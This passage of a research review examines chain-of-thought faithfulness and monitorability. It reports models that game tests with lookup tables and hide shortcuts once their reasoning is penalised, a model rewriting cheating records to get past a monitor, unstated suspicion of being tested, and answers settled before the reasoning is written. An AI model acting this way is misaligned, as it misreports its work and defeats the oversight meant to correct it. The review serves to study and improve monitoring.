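| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 1.16 → 1.71 | 3.95 → 5.32 | 50 → 41 |
| Mistral-7B, SVAMP | 1.04 → 2.01 | 2.91 → 4.55 | 70 → 69 |
| Mistral-7B, StrategyQA | 0.07 → 0.72 | 0.21 → 0.64 | 77 → 84 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.58 → 1.33 | 3.47 → 4.66 | 90 → 87 |
| Qwen3-8B, SVAMP | 0.54 → 0.98 | 1.93 → 3.95 | 97 → 95 |
| Qwen3-8B, StrategyQA | 0.09 → 0.45 | 0.15 → 0.35 | 87 → 91 |
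| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.59 → 1.12 | 2.54 → 3.87 | 90 → 90 |
| Qwen3-4B, SVAMP | 0.47 → 0.91 | 1.54 → 3.16 | 93 → 93 |
| Qwen3-4B, StrategyQA | 0.03 → 0.58 | 0.15 → 0.48 | 87 → 86 |

The paper summarizes the replaced-step results as 1.4 to 2 times higher faithfulness on GSM8K and SVAMP and 4 to 18 times higher on StrategyQA. Qwen3-8B's GSM8K score is an exception, having risen 2.3 times. The StrategyQA multiples are large mainly because the scores started near zero. After training, replacing a step on StrategyQA makes the original answer about 1.6 to 2.1 times less likely, which is close to the effect on GSM8K for the two Qwen models before training.

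The truncation score, which comes from deleting a step and everything after it, is a useful separate check because LIFT doesn't train on truncated traces. It rose in all nine comparisons, by 1.3 to 3.2 times, so the models didn't just become more sensitive to strange facts. But some of the difference could come from the comparison models, which had trained on answers without reasoning and may have learned to rely less on their traces. Mistral-7B also lost nine points of accuracy on GSM8K, although the paper reports no significant change.

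Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, make smaller edits, such as swapping a plus sign for a minus sign. Their training loss is

L = L_task − λ · KL( p(answer | original trace) ‖ p(answer | altered trace) ),

so the model does better if the swap changes its answer probabilities. On GSM8K, the share of correctly answered questions where such an edit changed the answer rose from 22.4% to 85.1%, while accuracy fell by less than a point. In one example, the altered trace reads 20 + 8 = 12. An ordinary model keeps the answer 12, and the trained model changes it to 28. Akter and colleagues take this as proof that the model depends on its trace. It does, but 28 is the wrong answer to the question, and a careful solver would have noticed the wrong sign.

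*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) also credits steps for how much an intervention changes the model's confidence in its answer, but uses the credit to make reasoning more efficient.

### Closing the route around the trace

Information in the question can reach the answer through the written trace, or directly, because the model can still read the question while it writes the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* describes training that weakens the direct route. The model generates its outputs and receives its rewards as in ordinary GRPO, and only the update to its weights changes. The researchers tried four versions:

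- The update mask stops the answer tokens from reading the question while the system calculates the update.
- The gradient mask lets the answer read the question but stops training from strengthening that connection directly.
- CoT gradient lets only the positions in the trace contribute directly to the weight update.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the question and trains the model to cope with the disturbance.

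In the first experiment, a 1-billion-parameter model solved arithmetic problems that came with a guess attributed to a Stanford professor. The guess was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, the model increasingly followed wrong guesses, but its traces rarely contained them. All four versions made the guess appear in the trace much more often. CoT gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

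Next, models repaired faulty programs and earned rewards for passing a set of visible tests. They could cheat with a lookup table that lists the expected output for each test, and models trained with every version of the method learned to do this. They passed nearly all the visible tests, but their success on hidden tests leveled off at about 32%. The trace almost never showed the table with ordinary training or the gradient mask, but it often did with the other three versions.

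The third experiment is the most convincing because the shortcut was new to the model. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without hints and added wrong hints only at test time. CoT gradient didn't make the model less likely to follow these hints. But when the model followed one, about 90% of its traces showed the hint's influence at least implicitly, whereas ordinary training made such traces less common over time.

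The shortcuts mostly remained, but readers could see them, which is useful for monitoring. But some of these traces are less open than the phrase "stated openly" suggests. The arithmetic measure counts any trace that contains the guessed value, and the main code measure checks for the lookup table. In one published example, traces from all three of the more open versions contain a promise of a corrected program, followed by the table. A monitor could catch this cheating, even though the accompanying text calls it a repair.

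### Varying the question instead

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, leave the trace intact and change the question. They reward a trace if it helps another model predict what the first model would have answered to a different version of the question:

1. The system creates two versions of a question, one with a cue and one without. The cue might be the user's opinion or a leaked answer key.
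2. The model answers both.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the trace and answer for the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
4. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its trace to be explicit about the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a trace that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
5. The model trains toward traces that led to right predictions and away from those that didn't.

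This training discourages the model from hiding the influence of cues, but not from following them. In one example, a woman asks whether she was wrong to eat the donut her husband was saving, and says she thinks she wasn't. Before training, the model agrees with her and argues that the offense was minor. After training, it reasons that eating the donut was inconsiderate, writes that it will adjust its response to fit her view, and gives the same answer as before.

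Most answers don't change because of a cue, so plain accuracy would reward a simulator for assuming that no cue ever matters. Hase and Potts instead use

G-mean = √(recall × (1 − false-alarm rate)),

where recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator identifies. Detecting influence everywhere or nowhere scores zero. For gpt-oss-120b, training raised this score by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. A simulator that saw only the answers hardly improved, so the additional information was in the traces. Asking for faithful reasoning in the prompt worked much less well. The trained Qwen3-235B model beat the best such prompt by 25 points.

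Gains were much smaller, about 2 points of simulator accuracy, when the second question was related to the first rather than the same question without the cue. For example, it might ask for the least of something instead of the most. On two of the four datasets, accuracy improved because the model's answers became easier to predict without the trace.

The training also failed to generalize to cues that argue against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% on cues favoring an answer but only from 53% to 57% on cues against one. Hase and Potts note that language models have trouble with negation. Another possible explanation is that the model learned only to admit when it agrees with someone. The low false-alarm rate shows that it doesn't do this indiscriminately, but if it had learned to report whatever swayed it,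 the direction of the cue should matter less.

In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) treat faithful reasoning as part of a broader goal of making models' descriptions of themselves consistent with their behavior across many inputs. This requires training and testing on a wide range of inputs, and Hase and Potts found no transfer even between their two kinds of question pair.

### An answer can depend on a misleading step

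*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for a faithful trace: each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the reasoning, the trace must disclose every critical cause, and the reasoning must be sound. LIFT and the operator swaps target the first two. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* likewise points out that a trace can be necessary for the answer and still omit something important from the prompt.

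Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem whose prompt suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation with an intermediate value of 0.8, and researchers who analyzed its internal activations found that it had worked backwards from the 4. Changing the 0.8 might well have changed the final answer, so the trace could have passed a dependence test even though it was a rationalization written as a calculation.

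In a milder case, a trace gives a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 without comment and gets the right perimeter. Barez and colleagues point out that the answer may still depend on the faulty step, because calculating the hypotenuse is part of the solution. But anyone who followed the written steps would get a different perimeter.

Training answers to depend on the written steps might encourage misleading text. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) warns that optimization pressure could lead a model to use words in ways people don't, including to hide messages in ordinary-looking text. The model's answers would then depend on words that a reader would misunderstand. The *LIFT* paper itself warns that a trained model could appear more faithful than it is.

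### A sound answer can survive a missing step

Suppose a model calculates 17 × 24 as 340 + 68 = 408, then checks the result with 480 − 72 = 408. If someone deletes either calculation, the answer should stay the same. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) generalizes this to a model with k independent routes to an answer, where removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them. The paper notes that a model whose answer changes after 37% of removals might therefore have about three routes. The model might also not be using most of its steps, and the removal test can't distinguish between these explanations.

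LIFT has the same problem. One of its examples asks whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of dance music, at a funeral. Before training, every step scores zero, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the answer was predetermined. After training, the steps score about 3, so replacing one makes the answer roughly 20 times less likely. But the question itself says that funerals are somber and don't usually involve dancing, so a sensible person would still say yes after reading an irrelevant sentence in the middle of the argument.

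Reasoning models often recover when their written steps are altered. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) altered steps in the traces of nine models and let each model continue. In one trace, they replaced a step with an encyclopedia passage about slavery. The model wrote that the passage had nothing to do with its problem about a two-digit number, then returned to the problem. Most models recovered from nearly all the alterations. They had solved every problem before the experiment, so some may have started over, and the encyclopedia passages made the text they wrote at least 50% longer on average. But expressions of doubt rose sharply after most alterations, and inserting "Wait" often helped the models recover.

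LIFT would discard a trace like this because the correction keeps the score low. It would also discard a trace in which the model silently ignores the replaced step. The two traces differ greatly in honesty, because only the first lets a reader see what happened. A better filter would keep traces that openly reject the irrelevant fact.

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) partly make this distinction. They insert faulty reasoning and count a change of position as consistent if the model identifies the flaw that led to it. They found 49.7% of outputs from 12 open models unfaithful, mostly because of unexplained inconsistencies. But their definition of faithfulness also requires the inserted text to change either the position the model's reasoning takes or its answer. A model that openly rejects the faulty argument and returns to its original answer therefore counts as unfaithful, which seems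 too strict.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) test checks more fairly in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*. They measure how much altering the numbers in a step changes the probability of the final answer, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. The step's score is the average size of the two effects. Suppose altering a check lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.96 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.90 to 0.30 when they are altered. The effects are 0.02 and 0.60, so the check scores 0.31, even though altering it made almost no difference when the earlier steps were intact.

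Redundancy doesn't explain everything. About 35% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote on MATH problems scored 0.005 or less, and some checks had no effect even when the model needed them. In one case, after the researchers altered the earlier numbers, the model ignored a correct check and gave a wrong answer. The test alters only numbers, and like other tests that force an answer, it may undervalue steps that plan or express doubt.

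*Faithfulness as Information Flow* offers perhaps the clearest example of a model that was more open about what influenced its answers but, by one measure, depended less on its written reasoning. When a hint changed its answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of traces, compared with 54.3% for a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Yet blocking access to the trace changed Qwen3-8B's answer probabilities less than the other model's. The researchers conclude that this measure of dependence is unreliable, and their gradient-based measure did favor Qwen3-8B. A model may also be able to describe a hint's influence accurately without needing the description to reach its answer.

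The same is true of a model's statements about its own progress. Replacing "I'm about 80% sure" with an irrelevant fact shouldn't change the answer, so LIFT would score the sentence near zero whether or not it was accurate. Simulation is a more promising test for such statements, because a simulator could use them to predict how often completions from that point succeed. Hase and Potts, however, trained their models only on predictions of answers.

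## How training can change the text and not the self-assessment

A model rarely needs a sentence like "I'm about 80% sure" to reach its answer, so training can change that sentence without changing much else. More generally, if a reward depends on a trace, the model can get a higher reward by reasoning better or by writing differently, and training reinforces whichever change is easier to find.

### Better reasoning or different wording

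Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already writes occasionally. Suppose the reward rises when a trace omits a certain phrase, which happens by chance in 20% of traces, and also when it uses a better method, which happens in 1%. In a group of eight traces, the chance that at least one omits the phrase is 83%, while the chance that at least one uses the better method is only 8%. The model will probably learn the omission first. If omitting the phrase earns the full reward by itself, every trace soon gets the same score, the advantages fall to zero, and training no longer reinforces the better method.

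Mellum2 is a language model with separate versions for ordinary and extended reasoning. Its developers penalized the ordinary version for using words that signal reflection, to keep that style of thinking out of its responses. According to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), mathematics responses near the end of training contained an average of 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. The rate per 1,000 characters fell less, from 0.75 to 0.21, so the responses must also have been much shorter. We can't tell from these numbers whether the model stopped rechecking its work or only stopped saying so. The developers did not apply the penalty to the extended-reasoning version on mathematics and reasoning tasks.

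Rewording can also defeat a monitor. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview describes asking the model to rewrite records of cheating so that a monitor would be less likely to notice the cheating. After one rewrite, the monitor still caught every tested type of cheating often enough to count as a severe issue. When the model could make up to 50 edits and see the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the types fell below that threshold. Anthropic considers the second test unrealistically harsh because the company doesn't train models against this monitor. Such training would give a model far more than 50 attempts, although the model wouldn't normally see the monitor's reasoning.

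Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for calculating which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Researchers could use it, for example, to investigate whether a model starts writing more statements of confidence because they are accurate or because they tend to appear in successful traces.

### What each reward reads

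The methods in the earlier sections put different pressures on a trace, depending on what the reward reads and which tokens it trains.

| What the reward reads | Examples | Tokens trained | How to earn more without reasoning better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | penalties on certain words, a monitor's verdict, process reward models | the trace | write what the reader prefers |
| Forced answers | S-GRPO, anytime training, meta reinforcement fine-tuning, progressive confidence shaping | the trace, and in some methods the forced answers too | write the answer down earlier or later |
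| Completions | progress measured by a separate prover | the trace | leave hints that help the prover |
| Activations | RLCM, which rewards a margin in a probe's confidence | the trace | write in a way that makes the probe's job easier |
| Stated confidence, checked against the outcome | outcome reward plus Brier score | the trace, the answer and the report | base the report on the difficulty of the question |

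The source of the training labels doesn't determine which row a method belongs in. Setlur and colleagues define progress by completions, but during reinforcement learning a trained verifier predicts that progress from the text. The reward therefore depends on wording, and the model can exploit the verifier's mistakes, including any bias toward a particular style. Measuring progress with fresh completions would avoid this problem but take much more compute.

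Truncated-reasoning self-distillation isn't in the table because it uses an imitation loss instead of a reward. Its loss covers only the answer, but training still made the traces much shorter, so leaving the reasoning tokens out of the loss doesn't keep the reasoning unchanged.

### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

The closest evidence comes from an accident at Google, described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning solutions that earn the reward without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning. During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

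If the 26% increase applies to the same shortcuts as these percentages, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from about 89 to 80. So the model still mentioned most of its shortcuts, probably in fewer or less obvious words. A developer who tracked only the vocabulary would have concluded that the problem was more than half solved.

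Google's fuller account, in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), describes a small run that didn't contribute to any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This comparison is the best evidence that the penalty caused the change, although the two runs may have differed in other ways. Cheng (2026) quotes the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* and adds that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, still scores higher than all current models on a test of how well models can control what they write in their reasoning. A model with that control could presumably stop mentioning a topic in its reasoning with less effect on its behavior.

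OpenAI had reported a similar problem in 2025, when a model penalized for writing about cheating learned to cheat without writing about it.

Anthropic's accident was larger, but its effects are less clear. A technical error gave the reward code access to the reasoning in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating graphical interfaces, office work and a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases, preference models, which score how good a response seems, also received the reasoning. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed the final model's reasoning, but thinks it plausibly had some effect on the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

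In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research counts this as at least the second independent incident. An earlier error had exposed Opus 4.6's reasoning in under 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training, and Claude Opus 4's reasoning had been exposed because priorities about whether to avoid this were unclear. Redwood estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours by reading a random sample of what the reward code received, but acknowledges that Anthropic's safety case didn't rely much on the reasoning text.

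But Redwood suspects that Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's mainly because ordinary training on responses carries over to the reasoning, rather than because of these accidents. It guesses that this happens because the models don't sharply distinguish between thinking and responding. If a model learns not to sound uncertain in its answers, it may also stop sounding uncertain in its traces. Anthropic agrees that training can shape the reasoning indirectly, and the shorter traces after self-distillation are a milder example of the same carryover. Such carryover makes it harder to protect a trace by hiding it from the reward.

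Redwood also distinguishes a model's tendency to write something down from its need to do so, and thinks that training against the trace mostly affects the tendency. A model multiplying two long numbers needs to write out some of the steps, so training can't easily remove them. But it doesn't need to write that the calculation is going badly, so self-assessment is among the easiest parts of a trace to change.

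Anthropic argues that on hard problems, Mythos Preview's hidden reasoning is limited in how sophisticated it can be, because the model can't use its trace for a long chain of reasoning about information it leaves out. But a model doesn't need a long chain of reasoning to register that it has already found an answer, or that it is being tested. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports signs from interpretability tools that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of behavioral testing transcripts but wrote nothing about it in its reasoning. This shows that a judgment about the model's own situation can be missing from an otherwise readable trace, though nothing connects the omission to the technical error.

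### Readable traces that reveal less

Traces can also become misleading when no reward or penalty depends on them. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on three tasks with deliberate loopholes. In a coding task, the model could write a program that worked only for the two tests it had seen. In a mathematics task, any negative number counted as correct. In the third, the model translated mathematical statements into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and could earn the reward with a trivial statement that compiled.

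On the mathematics and Lean tasks, the outcome reward alone made a monitor much less accurate at spotting the loophole. The traces read like genuine attempts and contained correct intermediate steps, but the models' answers used the loophole. Adding a reward for traces that the monitor judged innocent made the problem worse on all three tasks. On the coding task, the model cheated less for about the first 400 steps, apparently because better behavior was easier to reach at first. Then it learned to fool the monitor and went back to cheating.

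Anwar and colleagues also had a language model score the traces from 0 to 4 for legibility and for coverage, which is how completely the trace explains the path to the answer. Legibility stayed above 3.9 in every case. The table shows coverage at the end of training.

| Reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Outcome and monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
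| Outcome, monitor and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

In the second row, on coding and mathematics, the monitor reward produced traces that seemed much more complete, but the monitor surprisingly became worse at telling whether the model was cheating. A thorough account of how a model reached its answer can still be wrong, and a completeness score doesn't necessarily detect this.

The information reward in the last row is closer to a forced-answer reward, because it measures how much a trace tells us about the answer that follows. For question x, trace z and output o, the estimate is

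I = log p(o | z, x) − log [average of p(o | z_k, x) over the traces z_k in the group].

If an output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace but averages 0.3 across the group, the estimate is log 3, or about 1.1. If every trace makes the output equally likely, the estimate is zero. Without using labels for which outputs were cheating, this reward greatly reduced cheating and kept the monitor accurate on all three tasks, though less cleanly on Lean.

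A model could earn this reward by copying its answer into the trace. Anwar and colleagues found no such copying in their main experiments, so they trained the much larger gpt-oss-120b on science questions, using some prompts that mentioned the reward. Under an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of traces contained the answer at least twice. This rose to 55.1% when the prompt said that the evaluator rewards reasoning that makes the answer predictable. A more detailed prompt describing the formula and how to exploit it produced 26.0%. With only an outcome reward, the detailed prompt produced 2.0%, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the copying.

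A judge model labeled only about 1% of the traces as deliberate gaming, and Anwar and colleagues conclude that current models don't seem to game the reward. That conclusion may be too generous. The information estimate was about a quarter higher with the prompt that produced the most copying (0.064 against 0.051), although the copying may not have caused the increase. If other traces in the group lead to the same answer, repeating it earns little reward, which limits the damage. Still, training can change a model's wording without any intent to game the reward, and here the wording changed a lot with little evidence of intent.

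### Text that training leaves behind

Some text stays in a trace only because it used to accompany success. Researchers call this vestigial reasoning, after organs that no longer serve a purpose. Suppose a model learns to factor quadratic equations by listing every pair of factors. At first, traces with a list succeed more often, so training reinforces listing. Later, the model learns to find the factors without the list. It may still write the list, because a right answer earns the same reward with or without it.

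GRPO can also reinforce useless text by chance. If four of eight traces are right, each right trace has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Suppose the phrase "this is going well" happens to appear in three of the right traces and one of the wrong ones. Its advantages add up to +2 even if it had no effect. Over many groups, such accidents should cancel out. But if the phrase spreads to nearly every trace before that happens, few traces without it are left for comparison, and training puts little pressure on the model to drop it.

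A model's reports on its own progress could start out accurate and become uninformative during training, even if nothing rewards deception. Early on, the model might write "now I'm confident" mostly when an attempt is going well. If the sentence becomes a fixed part of successful traces, the model may go on writing it at the same place in every trace, including the bad ones. Yu and colleagues' finding that answers can come to depend less on the trace during training would fit this account, though it doesn't show that the text was ever useful.

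Pressure for brevity should remove some of these leftovers. S-GRPO and Just-Enough Thinking apply such pressure, while progressive confidence shaping doesn't. But an accurate progress report also uses tokens and usually doesn't help the model answer, so a reward for brevity discourages accurate reports as well as empty ones. It may also encourage the model to compress its reasoning until people can't follow it.

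### Are rewards on cut traces safer?

Google's penalty depended on what the text said, whereas most rewards on cut traces depend on what the text leads to. There is a good argument that the second kind is safer. Suppose a trace contains the sentence "I'll just return the expected test results." With a penalty on the text, deleting that sentence raises the reward even if the program stays the same, but with a forced-answer reward, deleting it makes no difference unless the answer changes. A confident tone doesn't make a forced answer match the answer key either. The forced-answer reward therefore gives the model no particular reason to sound persuasive or hide its intentions.

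Anthropic applied similar reasoning when it added training tasks that penalize a model for exceeding its authority. These tasks don't reward completing the work, so the model gains nothing from misbehaving more discreetly. Training on cut traces usually does reward the outcome. If the outcome check has a loophole, the model can exploit it in its forced answers too, and text that leads to the loophole quickly will look like rapid progress.

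The opposing argument is that forced-answer rewards still shape the text, though less directly. They reinforce tokens in the trace according to how those tokens affect a measurement. The model that reads the cut trace usually has the same weights as the one that wrote it, so it could learn to respond to cues that a human reader would miss. The model can also change the point at which it writes something down, which matters a great deal for progress reports.

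Suppose a model working on a Countdown puzzle has a promising guess almost at once. If it has to answer immediately, it gives the right equation 30% of the time. After it writes "it's probably 467 + 524 − 55, let me check", it gives the right equation every time. Before weighting, the bonus from progressive confidence shaping is 0.35 if the model writes that sentence before the 20% cut and 0.63 if it writes it between the 40% and 60% cuts. The model therefore gets a larger bonus by waiting to write down its guess. With Gai and colleagues' weight of 0.01, the difference in advantage is only about 0.003, but if all eight traces are correct, the ordinary advantages are zero and the traces differ in advantage only because of timing.

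S-GRPO would favor the early sentence because the first correct forced answer gets the highest reward. Two models that knew equally much could learn to write the same sentence at different points in their reasoning. A reader who used its position to judge when each model found the answer would be misled about at least one of them. This case is hypothetical, and the published results don't show how often it happens. But it shows that a reward isn't necessarily harmless to self-assessment just because it never judges the wording.

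The design that seems safer therefore protects some parts of the trace better than others. It gives a model less reason to conceal a shortcut than Google's accidental penalty did, but it directly affects the timing of answers, which a progress report is supposed to describe.

Redwood suggests testing whether a reward depends on the reasoning trace by changing only the trace and checking whether the reward changes. Forced-answer rewards depend on the trace by design, so they would fail this test. A more useful version would paraphrase the cut trace before forcing an answer. If the reward stayed the same, it probably wouldn't depend on private cues in the wording. Anthropic ran a related test on Mythos Preview and found that replacing its reasoning with a paraphrase didn't hurt its performance on mathematics problems. But a paraphrase keeps each statement in its original place, so it can't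 show that a model had its answer long before writing it down.

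## Tests that compare what a model writes with what it has settled

To learn whether a model had settled on its answer long before writing it down, researchers need information from outside the text. They can get it from forced answers or activation probes, then check how much of that information a reader could have found in the trace.

### Three predictions at every cut

Boppana and colleagues make this comparison in *Reasoning Theater*. They collected traces from DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two sets of four-option questions. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mainly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond consists of 198 graduate-level science questions. At successive points in each trace, three methods predict the letter that the model will eventually choose:

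- An activation probe that pools activations across the trace gives each letter a probability. The researchers trained it on MMLU and applied it to GPQA-Diamond without further training.
- For the forced answer, they compare the model's probabilities for the four letters.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads the text so far and either names a letter or replies "N/A".

If the first two methods predict the final answer well and the monitor can't, the model apparently has information about its answer that it hasn't written down. Boppana and colleagues call this gap performativity, but say in a summary of the work that the word isn't meant to imply deception.

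To express the gap as one number, they fit a smooth curve to each method's accuracy over the trace and compare the slopes. On MMLU, the probe is accurate from the start, so its curve rises slowly, while the monitor's rises faster as it catches up. If position in the trace runs from 0 to 1, a slope difference of 0.417 means the monitor gained roughly 42 percentage points more accuracy than the probe over the trace. A difference near zero means the two improved by about the same amount.

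| Model and questions | Probe vs. monitor | Forced answers vs. monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| gpt-oss-120b, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| gpt-oss-120b, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

On hard questions, the gap nearly vanishes for DeepSeek-R1 but only halves for gpt-oss-120b. The probe worked poorly for gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond, averaging 50.7% accuracy, but forced answers, which don't use the probe, give much the same result.

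One MMLU question asks what the term "New World Order" meant. From the start, the probe assigned a probability of over 90% to the answer DeepSeek-R1 eventually gave. The model nevertheless wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times while the probe's reading stayed the same.

Larger models settled earlier on the same MMLU questions. Averaged over all positions, probes predicted the final answer 55% of the time for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 64% to 73% for models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and 88% for the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The smallest model's probe started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the trace. The smaller models differ from DeepSeek-R1 in more than size, because they are Qwen models trained on its outputs. Some of their probes may also have trained badly, since results for the 14- and 32-billion-parameter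 models varied erratically from layer to layer.

The probes were accurate enough to use for early stopping. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 once its probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of the accuracy, so the skipped text would have improved accuracy only slightly.

The size of the gap also depends on how readily the monitor reports a preference. It is prompted to treat discussion of the options as neutral and to reply "N/A" unless it finds a clear preference, so it might miss the stated leaning in a trace that contains "B sounds familiar, but let me check the others." This can happen only when the model leans towards an answer early, which is common on MMLU and rarer on GPQA-Diamond, so these misses could exaggerate the difference between the two sets of questions. Repeating the comparison with a monitor that reports weaker preferences would show by how much.

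### Doubts in confident traces

Boppana and colleagues also had the monitor mark every step where a model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. They then picked out the traces in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or higher from start to finish, which were 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces.

These confident traces contained 0.020 such turns per step, compared with 0.045 in the others. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 0.053 and 0.096. The paper's abstract describes the turns as occurring "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's reading. The numbers support a weaker conclusion, because confident traces still contained about half as many turns per step as the others. Easy questions probably produce both high confidence and few doubts, so comparing several traces for the same question would be more informative.

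The timing of the turns is harder to interpret. The researchers defined a belief shift as a change of 20 percentage points in the probability of the leading answer between two steps. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered about twice as often in the ten-step windows after a shift as in other windows, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. gpt-oss-120b reconsidered in 59% of windows after a shift and 35% of windows without one on MMLU, but the trend reversed on GPQA-Diamond. The results also changed with the window length and the threshold.

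A "wait" in the trace is therefore some evidence that the question is hard for the model, but weak evidence that its answer is changing at that moment. For the trace to report the model's progress accurately, a "wait" would also have to appear when the answer changes.

### A readable answer may not be a decision

A probe can predict the final answer even if the model hasn't settled on it. On easy questions the model is usually right, so a probe that detects which option the model represents as true will also predict its choice. The answer a probe detects may also be provisional. In one of Boppana and colleagues' examples, the probe reached 90% for a line of code's Python 2 output. Both the model's text and the probe's reading changed once the reasoning took into account that the question was about Python 3.

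Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, investigate a different source of error. Just before a model writes the name of a possible answer, its activations must contain the information needed to write that name. A probe might detect this information, which could then be mistaken for a decision.

They tested this on synthetic puzzles with several possible answers. They trained two probes at the token before a trace first named a wrong candidate, one to predict the candidate about to appear and the other to predict the final answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time. The final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, barely better than the 18.6% expected from guessing. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, at 86.7% and 24.0%.

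For Qwen, the final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. A probe predicted the answer 18% of the time sixteen tokens beforehand and 86% of the time one token beforehand. Two tokens after the model wrote the answer, the probe's accuracy had fallen to 39%.

They also replaced the model's internal state just before it named one candidate with its state just before it named another. The model then named the second candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. The experiment was exploratory, and a state just before a word would be expected to help produce that word. Still, it shows that a probe can read a candidate that has little influence on the final answer.

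The result doesn't hold in every setting. Han, Kim and Jeon also tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions with the kind of pooled probe that Boppana and colleagues use. The probe beat a simple baseline by 63 points when predicting the model's final answer, but by only 23 when predicting the next option mentioned. It could predict the final answer even before the trace had referred to any option by letter. When the model's answer was wrong, the probe predicted that wrong answer 80% of the time and the correct one only 12%, so it wasn't merely detecting which option was correct.

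This supports the measurements in *Reasoning Theater*, though the researchers don't take it as evidence of when the model decided. The model, task, probe and positions all differ from those in the puzzle experiment, so they can't identify what reversed the result. They also failed to find early answers in a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A quarter of the way through its traces, their probe was right 29% of the time, against a baseline of 27%. That probe pooled only 64 tokens, which probably made it weaker.

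*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* shows a similar separation in arithmetic. Probes could read the carried digits from the activations, but the model's forced answers changed considerably during the trace and usually became reliably correct only near its end. The paper recommends checking whether the model currently prefers the answer a probe finds, whether that preference lasts, and whether intervening on it changes the output.

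Intervening on a model's activations can at least show that the information a probe finds is connected to the answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), probes applied before any reasoning scored above 0.9 on most tasks, where 0.5 is chance. Pushing the activations along the direction the probe had found flipped answers much more often than pushing them in unrelated directions. The paper leaves open whether the push changes a decision the model has already made or biases the reasoning that follows.

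A probe's position in the text affects its results for stated reasons as well as for answers. *Why2Speak* (2026) finds that probes agree best with a model's stated reasons after the model has written its reasoning. It finds no comparable agreement earlier, which suggests that the model constructs the reasons as it writes.

Even so, probes can reveal changes that a monitor cannot find. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) examines 119 cases in which a model's forecast shifted but its reasoning did not mention the change, and the probe's readings shifted too. In the same work, answers forced without any reasoning matched the model's usual answer on 67% of test questions, so a forced answer alone would often suggest that the reasoning had changed nothing.

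### Whether the text keeps up

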